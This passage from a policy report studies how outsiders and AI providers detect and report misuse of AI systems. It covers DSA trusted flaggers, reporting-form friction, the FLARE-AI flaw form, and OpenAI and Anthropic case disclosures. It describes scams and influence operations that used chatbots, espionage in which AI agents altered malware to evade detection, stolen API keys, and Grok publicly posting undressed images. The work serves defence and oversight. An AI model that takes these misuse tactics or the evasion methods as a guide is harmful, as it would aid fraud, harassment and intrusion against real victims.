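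Getting the status took some organisations several months. Applicants have to give the national regulator financial records, proof of their legal and language skills, and evidence that they take little or no money from platforms. One organisation spent six or seven months and more than 200 hours on its application. The French helpline e-Enfance could prepare 160 to 200 reports in 200 hours.

Trusted flagger status brings no funding. People in the study did the flagging on top of their other work, and one organisation gave it to whoever had time. One participant knew of organisations that don't apply because nobody will pay them for the work. Trusted flaggers therefore tend to serve causes that already have an established organisation behind them. Sekwenz and colleagues worry that other groups will stay unrepresented while the public assumes the DSA protects them. Victims of AI misuse could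 be one such group.

Sending the reports is also tedious. One participant described finding a violation, saving the evidence, writing a report, splitting it into 20, 30 or 60 smaller ones, and logging when the platform confirmed each one and when it removed the content. Reports have to be split because some forms limit the number of links. Meta's form accepted 20 at a time, whereas the organisation had previously sent a single email. Another participant could report only ten links at a time, through a page that expired after an hour. At that rate, reporting a network of 600 fake pages would take 60 submissions.

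These caps also affect the statistics. Debunk.org's average of about 18 pages per report to Meta may reflect the cap of 20 more than the size of the networks it found. Some flaggers put extra links in a free-text box, but they fear that those links will be left out of the platform's confirmations and public records.

Several participants already thought that reports were missing from the Commission's public database of platform decisions. When the researchers showed them screenshots from it, one guessed that it contained fewer than ten of their organisation's reports, though the organisation had sent tens. Another suspected that platforms record removals of flagged content as breaches of their own rules. That would help explain why flaggers' and platforms' counts differ so much. To confirm this guess, a flagger would have to compare its own log with a platform's internal records.

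Only seven of the 46 organisations then on the list (15%) took part in the study, after a single email with no reminder. Organisations with complaints may have been more willing to take part, though the most overworked ones may have had no time to reply. The researchers didn't interview any platforms or regulators. A platform might have said, for example, that a cap on links limits the damage if someone hijacks a flagger's account.

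Sekwenz and colleagues conclude that trusted flagger status makes platforms act on reports faster and more often. Seven interviews can't establish that, and some participants found the new portals slower than the emails they replaced. The study is much better evidence about the work of reporting, which participants knew firsthand.

### Why ordinary users stay silent

In its 2025 study *Between Click and Consequence*, Das NETTZ, a German group that works against online hate, asked ordinary users about reporting. In the main survey of 2,040 German-speaking social media users aged 18 to 69, 45% said they had reported problematic content at some point. Younger, better-educated and more left-wing people were more likely to have done so, as were people who worried about what such content does to society.

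The most common reason people gave for not reporting was that it seemed pointless (36%). 32% weren't interested enough in the content, 26% hadn't found a suitable channel, and 19% had no time. Only 13% mentioned the emotional strain.

Some evidence supports people who expect reporting to achieve little. Das NETTZ cites a test by the German non-profit HateAid, which reported 151 items as illegal to large platforms. The platforms removed 44% of them, and the share rose only to 54% after HateAid appealed. One interviewee, Lina, asked why she should bother reporting after TikTok promised a review and then did nothing.

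People are more likely to report online hate when they are the target. *Lauter Hass, leiser Rückzug*, a 2024 German survey that Das NETTZ helped publish, found that 34% of all respondents had reported online hate to a platform, compared with 74% of those it had affected personally. Victims of AI fakes will probably also be more likely than bystanders to report them, if they find out about them.

These percentages show how many people have ever reported something, so a person who reported one scam and scrolled past 99 others counts as someone who reports. The share of cases that people report must be lower, probably much lower, so none of these percentages can replace the one-fifth used in the invented example.

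### Where people give up

In May 2025, Das NETTZ also watched 20 users try to report a comment on Facebook, Instagram or TikTok while saying aloud what they were thinking. In the larger survey two months later, respondents saw insults, threats or racist comments that courts had found criminal. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a simulated version of the reporting process on Meta's platforms, TikTok or X.

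All three platforms let people report the content either as illegal, which makes the report a notice under the DSA, or as a breach of their community rules.

| | Meta | TikTok | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a fitting category | 61% | 75% | 82% |
| Used the DSA route | 9% | 2% | 11% |
| Gave up before the end | 3% | 6% | 9% |

Although all the content was illegal, hardly anyone used the legal route. X asks users at the start which kind of report to make, while TikTok lists illegal content as one of many subcategories. Because participants were randomly assigned a form, the gap between 11% and 2% probably comes from the forms, or perhaps from what people think of the two companies.

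The interviews help explain why even X's share was so low. People tended to pick the first category that fitted, such as hate speech, and never reached the option for illegal content. Others didn't feel able to judge what was illegal. Having to sign a declaration put one person off, because they feared a mistake would break the law.

Of those who chose the DSA route, 27% gave up, compared with 4% on the community-rule route. Because few people chose the DSA route to begin with, only about five out of 100 people asked to report a criminal comment would have completed a legal notice.

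The 27% is a rough figure because the published shares imply that only about 150 people took the DSA route, so the true rate could be from about 20% to 34%. People also chose their own route, and those who chose the DSA route may have differed from the rest. The simulation left out the steps where users enter their name and sign the declaration, so more people may abandon the real forms. But someone whose face is in a fake nude has a much stronger reason to finish than a survey respondent. The study also didn't cover advertisements, which is what the pharmacist in Ghent had to report.

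Reporting a post under a platform's community rules is easier than citing a law, and it isn't always a mistake. Das NETTZ describes a test in which the Spanish non-profit Maldita reported 58 posts to Facebook through the DSA channel. A week later, 93% were still online. Meta removed 17% of the posts that Maldita reported under the community rules. The numbers are small, and the two sets of posts may have differed, but this is the opposite of the result in the copyright experiment on X. Citing a law may help only when ignoring the report would put the company at risk, and a company usually risks less by ignoring a DSA notice than a copyright notice.

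When Das NETTZ asked what mattered in a reporting process, 80% of respondents wanted clearly explained categories, 71% a quick response and 67% detailed feedback. Interviewees were willing to point out that something was wrong but thought the platform should work out which law it broke. An AI company could easily do this by asking people what happened and classifying their answers itself. It would probably also get more weak reports, which somebody would have to sort.

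### Two clicks instead of twenty

Economists and designers call this kind of friction "sludge", meaning needless steps that make people give up on something they are entitled to. *Your report is important to us*, a February 2026 article by the disinformation research group EU DisinfoLab, describes the sludge in Meta's reporting process. Users first see categories such as hate speech and harassment, all of which lead to a report under Meta's own rules. They see the option for illegal content only if they scroll down. It opens a separate form, where Meta asks for extensive details of the legal violation and may ask whether they would rather report a breach of its rules.

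EU DisinfoLab thinks this is deliberate, because a community-rule report creates fewer obligations for the platform. It also notes that the DSA requires a well-substantiated notice largely for the platforms' benefit. The wording comes from L'Oréal v eBay and protects hosts from becoming liable just because they know in general that illegal content exists. A platform that makes it hard to substantiate a notice therefore exploits a rule meant to protect it.

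Platforms have an incentive to make reporting difficult, but the article can't prove that they do so deliberately. A carelessly built form and a deliberately obstructive one look much the same from outside, and Article 16 itself calls for a lot of information. In the Das NETTZ survey, 39% of people believed that platforms complicate reporting on purpose, but this is only evidence of their distrust.

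The European Commission opened proceedings against Meta on 30 April 2024, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram were breaking the DSA by not giving users a simple way to report illegal content (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). The Commission thought the design could be "confusing and dissuading", according to an article republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Meta denied any breach.

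The case led to a settlement of sorts on 30 November 2026, when the Commission made a set of promises by Meta legally binding. European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* gives the company four months to carry them out. The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) lists the main changes:

- Users will reach the reporting tool in two clicks instead of 11 to 20.
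- Meta will fill in the name and link for users who are logged in.
- Users will be able to choose a common category, such as fraud, instead of explaining the law.
- Meta will separate reports of illegal content from reports about its own rules.
- Meta will drop "emotionally manipulative" wording, including the suggestion that users consult a lawyer first.

If the new form covers advertisements, someone in the pharmacist's position will be able to pick "scam" and send the notice in a minute or two, almost three years after the case opened.

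The Commission does not appear to have made a final decision that any platform's reporting form breaks the DSA. Its finding against Meta was preliminary. The law firm Matheson described the €120 million fine against X as the only final finding of non-compliance up to then, and that decision concerned deceptive design, X's advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The plan that X later agreed with the Commission deals with transparency and data access, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). AliExpress, like Meta, made binding commitments. The Commission required AliExpress to provide a clearly labelled reporting button that people can use without an account.

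Meta's change will be a useful natural experiment. If cumbersome forms were deterring people from reporting, the number of notices should jump after March 2027 on Facebook and Instagram but not on platforms that keep their old forms. Researchers should also check the share of notices that Meta acts on, because an easier form may attract weaker reports.

### Reporting flaws in AI systems

No study like the one by Das NETTZ exists for AI. The closest work is about researchers who find flaws, many of whom keep quiet or tell only one developer. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) attributes this to a lack of legal protection and the absence of any system for passing reports on, but gives no figure for how often it happens.

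The paper by Longpre, Appel and 32 others proposes remedies for both problems. Researchers would use a standard flaw report, so that they could describe a problem once in a form every company can use. Companies would adopt legal language that protects good-faith research, because testing a model's safeguards can break its terms of service, and a researcher who reports the result admits to having run the test. Companies would also pay rewards for reported flaws, as software firms do for security bugs. A Disclosure Coordination Center would receive reports and send them to every organisation affected.

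Longpre and colleagues have since built a version of the form, called FLARE-AI. It begins with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intent use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the reporter answers yes to the third question, the form refers them to the appropriate authorities and accepts nothing further. Otherwise, their answers determine which fields appear. Six fields are required, and a thorough reporter can fill in up to 30. The software then suggests recipients based on the model named in the report. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that notifying a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more.

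### What a flaw report lacks for reporting a misuser

The pharmacist could fill in this form, since FLARE-AI accepts any incident that has caused harm. But the form is built to help a company fix a system, and she needs the company to find a person. The second question shows the difference, because it asks whether someone could misuse the system and not who did. A form for reporting misuse would have to ask about other things:

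- where the content appeared and when the reporter saw it
- the original file, if the reporter has it, and not just a screenshot
- any account name, API key, shared link or payment detail that might lead to the misuser
- how the reporter knows it is misuse, for instance because she never posed for the picture
- whether it would be dangerous for the misuser to learn who reported them

Most misuse reports also shouldn't be shared widely, because they contain accusations against particular people, which may be wrong, and may include a victim's intimate pictures. A report should usually go to the one provider that can act on it, and to the police or a hotline if necessary. Telling a dozen companies makes sense for a jailbreak, since one that works on one model may well work on others.

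A coordination centre could still help people who don't know which provider to contact. Staff could run the pharmacist's picture through each company's watermark checker and forward her report only to the company whose watermark they found.

The legal protections for researchers also don't suit victims well. Researchers need a promise that the company won't punish them for testing its system, but a victim hasn't tested anything and mainly needs the company to keep her name from the person she is reporting.

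Researchers helped design the form, so it isn't surprising that it suits them best. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including 14 academics and nine people from AI developers. One expert came from Thorn, which works on child protection, but few of the others represented victims. The people who tried early versions were security researchers reporting flaws they had found themselves. They asked for changes such as an "unknown" option, which would help victims too. Nobody has shown that a frightened person with a screenshot to report would finish the form.

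### A public channel without a public count

FLARE-AI opened to the public on 1 July 2026. In the WIRED article *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*, Knight (2026) reports that Avijit Ghosh of the AI company Hugging Face led its development with Elaine Zhu and Shayne Longpre. Knight suggests using it if a chatbot produces malware or a bomb recipe, leaks personal information or encourages delusions. A user would notice most of these in their own conversation.

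Neither Knight nor the developers said how many reports were received. At launch, Zhu and colleagues called the site a demo, and it delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to take them. There may never be a full count, because FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally and people can download a finished report and send it themselves. This protects reporters' privacy, but the site can't reveal patterns across reports unless the recipients pool what they get.

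Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Knight that such schemes can attract large numbers of reports, many of them not serious, and that they need credible organisations behind them. A bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026 would address the need for credible organisations by having the National Institute of Standards and Technology set standards for flaw reports and run a central database. The database would provide a count that doesn't yet exist, though mainly of flaws rather than misuse.

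### The forms and buttons in chatbots

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, four of which belong to major chatbot developers. Their comparison is probably the closest thing yet to an audit of AI companies' own reporting forms.

| Form | What it accepts | Required fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | 5 | Yes |
| Google's AI vulnerability programme | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | No |
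| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | 4 | No |
| OpenAI's Report Content | Safety incidents | 6–9 | No |

Only the last is meant for reports of harm that has already happened. It also collected the fewest kinds of information of the 12 systems, which may be easier for the reporter but gives OpenAI's reviewers less to search with. The table understates how open the companies are because it omits channels such as Google's separate form for illegal content and Anthropic's form for shared chats.

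The comparison covers what the forms ask for, but not whether people can find them, finish them or get a useful answer. Researchers could test this using Das NETTZ's method, by showing volunteers a case of misuse, randomly assigning each volunteer to a simulated version of a company's form, and counting how many completed reports contained information that could lead to an account.

They could test the buttons inside chatbots in the same way, though when someone misuses a chatbot, that person is normally the only one who sees the button.

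## Cases in which outsiders found AI misuse

People who misuse a chatbot are unlikely to report it themselves, but others sometimes notice the results and tell the provider. The most direct evidence of this comes from AI companies' reports on the scammers, hackers and propagandists they have banned. The companies describe in great detail what these people did but rarely reveal who first noticed the misuse.

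### How published cases began

Four of OpenAI's 2026 reports cover 11 cases. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* covers seven, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* covers two, and *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* cover one each.

| Report | Cases | First lead from outside | First lead from internal monitoring | Not stated |
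|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 7 | 1 (Meta) | 0 | 6 |
| June 2026 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| July 2026 | 1 | 1 (WhatsApp) | 0 | 0 |
| August 2026 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 11 | 2 | 0 | 9 |

Outsiders supplied the first lead in at least two of the 11 cases (18%), and conceivably in all of them. Most of the nine unexplained cases probably began with OpenAI's own monitoring, because a company has good reason to credit partners by name and to avoid telling misusers how it caught them. This is a guess about OpenAI's motives, and the cases don't show whether it is right.

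Meta owns WhatsApp, so both outside leads came from the same group of companies. Meta has its own investigators, who presumably know whom to contact at OpenAI. None of the 11 cases is known to have begun with a victim, a bystander or a hotline.

Some cases are hard to classify even when the provider says something about their origin. The August case began as an investigation into public, AI-generated social media posts, but OpenAI doesn't say whether an outsider or its own staff spotted them. The PromptFlux malware is also hard to classify because Google's own investigators found it by searching a public collection of files.

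It is also hard to count how many of Anthropic's misuse cases outsiders found. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* says the company finds suspicious activity through its detection tools, enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and it credits automated safeguards and its own investigators with identifying them. But an investigation can start with a tip from a partner, so the 832 accounts can't all be assumed to be internal finds.

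Published cases are also a small and unusual selection. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) warns that its cases are the most notable and novel activity the company found, not typical misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says that by October 2025 the company had reported just over 40 networks in 20 months, or about two a month. Anthropic was banning more than 60 accounts a month for cyber misuse alone. The figures aren't directly comparable, because one network can include many accounts, but most bans are clearly never published as cases.

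This selection could make the share of outside finds too high or too low. A security firm that discovers misuse will usually want to publish it, and journalists will write about it, whereas a provider can ban an account without disclosing it. But a provider may prefer to publish cases that make its own monitoring look good. The table also omits misuse that nobody discovered, so it can't be used to estimate recall.

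### A lead from WhatsApp

The case that began with WhatsApp involved a network of scammers very likely in Cambodia, probably in or around Poipet, a city known for scam compounds. They posed as lovers, investment experts, gambling companies and police officers. They used ChatGPT to write and translate messages to people on WhatsApp and Telegram, and to make pictures of forged passports and legal notices. Based on the scammers' conversations, OpenAI thinks they may have been in contact with hundreds of targets, some of whom lost thousands of dollars, but it could not verify the losses.

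OpenAI does not say what WhatsApp saw or how anyone linked the scam to ChatGPT. WhatsApp can't read its users' encrypted chats, except for messages that someone in the chat reports. The case may therefore have started when a target reported the messages to WhatsApp, not knowing that the complaint would reach an AI company.

WhatsApp had information, however it got it, that OpenAI would have struggled to get from its own monitoring. A request to translate an affectionate message looks much the same whether the sender is sincere or following a scam script. OpenAI describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or creating a website, that may be innocent or abusive depending on the context. An outsider who has seen where the message went can supply that context.

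OpenAI then found evidence that WhatsApp could hardly have seen, including the network's records of workers' debts, salary deductions and disciplinary fines. Some conversations mentioned apparent detention and attempts to escape, so some of the people sending the messages may themselves have been victims of trafficking. OpenAI banned the accounts and shared further information with other companies and the authorities.

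OpenAI doesn't say when it received WhatsApp's lead, when it banned the accounts, or whether it already suspected any of them. So it's impossible to tell whether OpenAI would have missed the network without the lead or only found it a few days later.

Targets of scams sometimes ask an AI company's chatbot about them without meaning to report anything. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that people were using ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to commit them. In every scam operation it had disrupted since its previous report, the company had also seen ChatGPT help people correctly recognise the scam. Some of these people may have pasted in messages that scammers had used ChatGPT to write.

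When someone asks a chatbot whether a message is a scam, the provider could ask for permission to pass the message to its investigators. This would reach people who would never look for a reporting form and give the investigators the exact wording to search for. Users would need to be free to refuse, because someone who asks whether a lover is a fraud may not want a stranger to read the conversation.

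### An expert nobody could find

Meta gave OpenAI a lead about propaganda in Africa. A ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, was writing articles and social media posts that praised Russia and criticised Ukraine, Britain and the United States. Some of the posts appeared on Facebook Pages that posed as news outlets in South Africa, Ghana, Kenya and Angola. Meta banned the Pages and OpenAI banned the account.

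An attentive reader could have noticed several warning signs. Facebook showed that people in Russia and Ukraine were running some of the Pages, and one Page, Kenya Watchtower, had originally been named Farmtown5. News websites in several countries carried articles by a "Dr Manuel Godsin", who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no trace of him in the university's library or in Norway's national research database, and his photograph matched one of a law student in St Petersburg. An online report had already said that he did not exist.

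The clues that exposed this fake expert didn't show which company's model had written his articles. One article on a Ghanaian website was garbled because somebody had removed ChatGPT's long dashes. A reader might have guessed from this that an AI system wrote the text, but probably not which one. OpenAI could link the article to ChatGPT because it had the original text to compare.

The user also seems to have used Google's Gemini for pictures. If Meta had told only OpenAI, the user might have lost access to OpenAI's tools but kept using Gemini. Outsiders who report this kind of operation should probably send the same evidence to several providers, even though most reports of misuse should go to only one.

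One of the Pages had about 3,000 followers, and three newer ones had almost none. A Page without readers has nobody to report it, so an investigator looking for networks is more likely than an offended member of the public to find it.

Newspaper editors are in a better position because they can check whether a contributor exists before they publish. Fake authors keep turning up. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, covers two more influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian, that used false journalists and a think tank. An editor who finds no record of a supposed academic has reason to check everything else that person has submitted and to warn other editors.

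### People who saw the fraud but not the AI

Some of OpenAI's other cases were partly public before OpenAI wrote about them. In one, fraudsters offered to recover scam victims' lost money. They invented at least six law firms and impersonated real lawyers and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The FBI warned the public in August 2025, and at least one impersonated law firm issued its own warning. OpenAI published the case in February 2026 without saying whether either warning had led it to the accounts.

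The law firm was in much the same position as the pharmacist in Ghent. It knew that it had not sent the messages, but it had no way to know that ChatGPT had helped write them. The fraudsters used ChatGPT mostly to translate their private messages and make them sound like an American lawyer's, and good English is not evidence of AI use.

A warning like this could still help an AI company find the fraudsters' accounts. If it lists their websites, telephone numbers and false names, every provider can search its own records for them. The people issuing the warning don't need to know which AI system the fraudsters used, or whether they used one at all, because the provider does the attribution, which outsiders find hardest. AI companies could therefore get outside leads with little effort by reading public fraud warnings, although names and numbers that belong to real victims of impersonation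 would produce some false matches.

In the August 2026 case, academics were best placed to notice something wrong. The Russian operators were promoting a supposed think tank called the International Burke Institute, whose website claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the site's experts and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere. One, on how governments manage migration, appeared under the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science.

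If she had seen the page, she would have known at once that it was false. But her complaint wouldn't have been about AI, because the site's articles had not come from ChatGPT. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the articles. An accurate report from her would have gone to the website's hosting company, which had no reason to tell OpenAI.

Spotting the site's oddest mistake also took some knowledge of languages. An article about Germany referred to the "Svetofor coalition". "Svetofor" means "traffic light" in Russian, and Germans call a coalition of the red, yellow and green parties a traffic-light coalition. A reader who knew both facts could tell that someone had probably translated the article from a Slavic language. That suggested the site was not what it claimed to be, but it did not show who was using ChatGPT.

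### What security firms can and can't see

Security firms investigate attacks from the victim's side, by examining infected computers, malicious files and the servers those files contact. They rarely see what the attacker typed into a chatbot, so the chatbot's provider and a security firm can each have evidence about the same attack that the other lacks.

In October 2025, OpenAI described three groups of accounts that had used ChatGPT to help with hacking. Two of these overlapped with groups that security firms had written about. Trellix had reported on attacks against South Korean diplomatic missions, and Proofpoint and Volexity had both tracked a group whose targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry.

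In at least one case, someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent fraudulent messages. A provider can look up such an address in seconds, and a match strongly suggests that the account belongs to the attacker, unless the attacker had taken over someone else's email. OpenAI doesn't say that it found the account this way, but any provider could run this check whenever a security firm publishes an attacker's addresses.

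The overlap with Trellix was looser. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had produced the malicious programs Trellix described. Trellix could have studied those programs at length without finding any sign of ChatGPT, even if the same people used it for other parts of their work.

Anthropic reports that a group it links to Russian espionage used Claude for much of its hacking and targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group broke into at least three companies that run Wi-Fi for hotels so that it could spy on selected guests. Microsoft published a report in July 2026 on this method, which it called CaptiveCrunch.

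Anthropic notes that Microsoft had described the method but doesn't say that Microsoft's report led it to the group. Anthropic could see parts of the operation that would have been much harder to see from outside, including how the group chose its targets and sorted what it stole. The group had also set up AI agents to check whether security products recognised its malware and to alter any that was recognised, while a security firm would have seen only that the files kept changing.

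Outsiders sometimes also identify the AI service that was misused. Gambit Security, a cybersecurity company, found that Russian-speaking criminals had used the coding assistant Cursor to break into a Belgian chemical company and six other companies in 2026, according to Fortune (2026), which cites Reuters. A firm that knows which service was used knows where to send its report, but the provider still needs something to search for, such as a username, a key or the exact time of the attack.

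### The owners of stolen keys

People whose AI accounts have been hijacked may also notice misuse. Anthropic describes attacks by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. The attackers stole a company's AI keys from its software suppliers and used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

The company could perhaps have noticed the extra activity on its account. Its report would have been very easy to act on, because a provider can cancel a stolen key without knowing who stole it. The attackers had three weeks, which suggests that nobody was watching closely or that their use was small compared with the company's own.

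One of the affiliates searched 1.8 million Android apps for keys and passwords that developers had left in the code. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro found thousands of AI keys by searching VirusTotal in much the same way. Because criminals are running similar searches, a researcher who finds a leaked key should report it promptly, even with no sign of misuse yet.

Another of these attackers claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, the companies evidently thought the reports were worth paying for. A provider should act on an accurate report without assuming that the person who sent it is harmless.

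### Grok's pictures on X

The most visible case of AI misuse was easy for outsiders to detect. Around the turn of 2026, people on X replied to photographs of women by asking Grok to undress them, and Grok posted the pictures publicly. Because the pictures came from Grok's own account, nobody needed a watermark to tell which company was responsible. Victims complained in public, and outside researchers could collect and count the replies.

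Unlike OpenAI in the WhatsApp case, X and xAI already had all the evidence, since their own systems had made and published every picture. The complaints mattered because they told regulators, journalists and other users what was happening, which made it much harder for the companies to do nothing. X restricted Grok's image tools in January, the same month the European Commission opened its investigation.

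This case is a reason not to judge outside reports only by how much new information they contain. If a company knows about misuse but has not made it a priority, a thousand complaints may change its mind even if they add nothing new. The case is therefore weak evidence that outsiders can find misuse that a provider has missed.

The public counts also covered only pictures that Grok posted publicly. People could make similar pictures in private chats with Grok, but researchers could not count those, and the woman in the photograph might never learn that they existed.

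### Public reports and company reports to hotlines

Most of the 1.5 million AI-related reports that NCMEC's child-protection hotline received in 2025 came from Amazon and concerned its own training data. Those reports don't show whether the public notices misuse.

The about 7,000 reports of users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material are more relevant. But if an AI company finds such material through its own classifiers and reports the user to NCMEC's hotline, as American law requires, that is still internal monitoring. A third-party report would come from a parent who finds the pictures on a child's phone, or from a school whose pupils are passing them around.

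The French hotline Point de Contact gets its reports from the public, but they cover every kind of illegal content. To show what AI misuse the public finds, a hotline would need to count the public's reports separately from companies' reports and record how many of the public's reports involved an AI provider that could be identified. It would also need the provider to say whether it already knew about the misuse. Hotline analysts check the reports they receive, so with those figures, hotlines could become the best source of evidence on what ordinary people find.

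### PromptLock, a false alarm

Researchers at New York University built PromptLock, ransomware that sends instructions to an AI model while it runs, as a prototype to study how such an attack might work. The security company ESET found the file on VirusTotal and announced it in August 2025. It looked like an important discovery until its academic origin became known.

ESET correctly determined that the file used a model to carry out its attack, but could not tell from the code who wrote the program or that no criminal was behind it. An auditor measuring the precision of outside reports would have to decide how to count this one, which described the software correctly but wrongly identified a case of misuse.

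PromptLock ran on an open-weight model, so no provider had an account to close. If it had contained a key to a commercial service, the provider might well have suspended the researchers' account, stopping their work until they could explain themselves. A provider that gets a report like this could reasonably limit what the account can do and ask its owner for an explanation before banning it, provided nobody seems to be in immediate danger.

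Researchers can also make such mistakes less likely by putting a name and contact address in the prototype's code. A criminal could do the same, so a provider would still have to check with the university.

False alarms of this kind may be more common than published cases suggest. Providers publish cases in which they banned someone, but have little reason to write about a tip that uncovered no misuse. An announcement of the first malware of its kind is also likely to reach more people than a later correction.

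### A case that came from inside the account

None of the 11 cases is reported to have begun with internal monitoring, but one depended almost entirely on evidence that outsiders could not have had. In that case, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who was helping to run a campaign to harass dissidents and influence opinion abroad, which the user called "cyber special operations".

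In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The operators had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

OpenAI searched for the campaign's hashtags and found the posts, which had attracted almost no attention. None of the videos on one YouTube channel had more than four views, and the most popular picture on the art site Pixiv had 108. The posts did not appear to have come from ChatGPT. An outsider could have found every post, checked the pictures for OpenAI's watermark, and correctly concluded from its absence that ChatGPT had not made them. The user was still misusing ChatGPT by relying on it for the campaign's paperwork.

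The paperwork also showed how large the effort was. According to one report, it had 300 operators in a single province. Another listed over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or less than 0.3%, had received over 300 shares or comments. Most people who came across one of the posts would therefore have thought it too insignificant to report. The operators also used many other tactics, including filing false complaints to get dissidents' accounts suspended.

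Outsiders had noticed parts of this operation. According to the ChatGPT user, social media platforms took down almost 200 of the accounts attacking Takaichi within a few days. In October 2023, Voice of America's Chinese service reported that fake obituaries of the dissident Jie Lijian were spreading online. About two years later, the user described how operators had made an obituary and pictures of a gravestone and posted them in bulk, which offered an explanation of who was responsible for what the journalists had found.

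OpenAI used such public traces to check what the user claimed. The user mentioned a "pro-Japan exhibition hall", a website that published dissidents' personal details. The same phrase was in the logo of a site that OpenAI had linked to a Chinese influence operation in 2024. The match makes the user's account of the campaign more credible, but OpenAI could not confirm all of it, and someone writing a status report for their superiors may well exaggerate.

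Some users reveal their misuse in conversations with the model. In another of OpenAI's cases, a network ran a fake dating service for Indonesian men. A few people in the network asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". The victims saw only a flirtatious receptionist, played partly by a chatbot and partly by a human with a script, while the scammers asked ChatGPT for daily reports that listed each victim and estimated how much more money they could take from him.

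### What outsiders find and what they rarely find

In the published cases, outsiders repeatedly found influence operations, scams, hacking and sexualised images of real people, all of which require the misuser to put something in front of strangers or break into their computers. But outsiders usually noticed the harm without knowing that AI was involved, and the provider discovered the use of AI. The main exception was Grok, where outsiders knew that AI was involved.

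Outsiders hardly ever found misuse when the misuser kept the output to themselves. In October 2025, OpenAI described accounts, apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, that had asked for proposals for large systems to monitor social media, and in June 2026 it described another user who wanted ideas for a system that would collect posts by "key persons" and send warnings about them. The people such a system would watch have no way to know that someone is designing it, and they may not find out even when it is running.

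The same is true of misuse that never gets beyond preparation. A small group of accounts, probably in China, used ChatGPT to draft flattering emails offering American officials and policy analysts paid work for a consulting firm. OpenAI suspected an attempt to recruit sources, but could not tell whether anyone had sent the emails. If they were never sent, there was no recipient to report them, and even if they were, recipients would have seen only a slightly too generous job offer.

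Anthropic's September 2026 report also covers biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. Outsiders would probably find these very hard to detect. They can't see someone asking a model about a pathogen or a weapon, and by the time there are visible signs, a report may come too late to help. In distillation, the provider is the victim and has the best view of the unusual traffic, though a rival's customers might notice that its new model's answers closely resemble those of an older model.

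Both the provider and outsiders might notice someone using an AI system to plan violence. OpenAI's systems flag conversations in which someone appears to be planning to hurt others, and human reviewers can tell the police if the threat is imminent, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*. A relative or flatmate who sees the screen could also report it, and might know whether the person owns a weapon or is writing a crime novel. None of OpenAI's 11 cases is known to have started with such a report, but they concern organised scams and influence campaigns, where a person who saw the screen would usually be a colleague.

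## How reporting systems are gamed, and the defences

A flatmate who reports someone for using a chatbot to plan violence may be telling the truth, or may want revenge after an argument about the rent. Many bad reports are honest mistakes, but some are deliberately false, and a clearer reporting form won't prevent those.

Laufer and Grupen (2022), in *Collective Obfuscation and Crowdsourcing*, distinguish false reports that hurt a person from false reports that mislead the operator of the reporting system. Their main example of the first kind is swatting, in which a caller invents a serious crime so that armed police confront the victim. They call the second kind "poison" reports, which make it harder to tell which other reports are true.

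The two kinds need different defences. Someone who loses an account because of a lie will probably complain, so an appeal can correct the decision. Appeals don't help against reports that only waste reviewers' time, because nobody appeals against them.

Laufer and Grupen also studied 5,164 call logs from 2017 from VOICE, a controversial US government hotline about crimes by immigrants, which opponents had spammed. Spam callers described UFOs, played music or stayed silent. Spam calls on the same theme used similar wording, which suggests that the callers had coordinated. This spam was easy to recognise, but Laufer and Grupen identified it by its subject matter, so they would have counted any convincing lie as a genuine report. The logs therefore can't show how many such lies the hotline received.

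### Fake copyright claims against T-shirt shops

According to Google's *Complaint* (2023), two men in Vietnam used at least 65 Google accounts to get rival T-shirt sellers' pages removed from its search results. They sent thousands of false copyright notices about more than 117,000 web addresses, and Google suspected that their notices about another half a million were also false. They claimed to represent Amazon, Taylor Swift and the Philadelphia Eagles, among others, and in some notices gave their company's name as "TESTTT" or "this is funny game".

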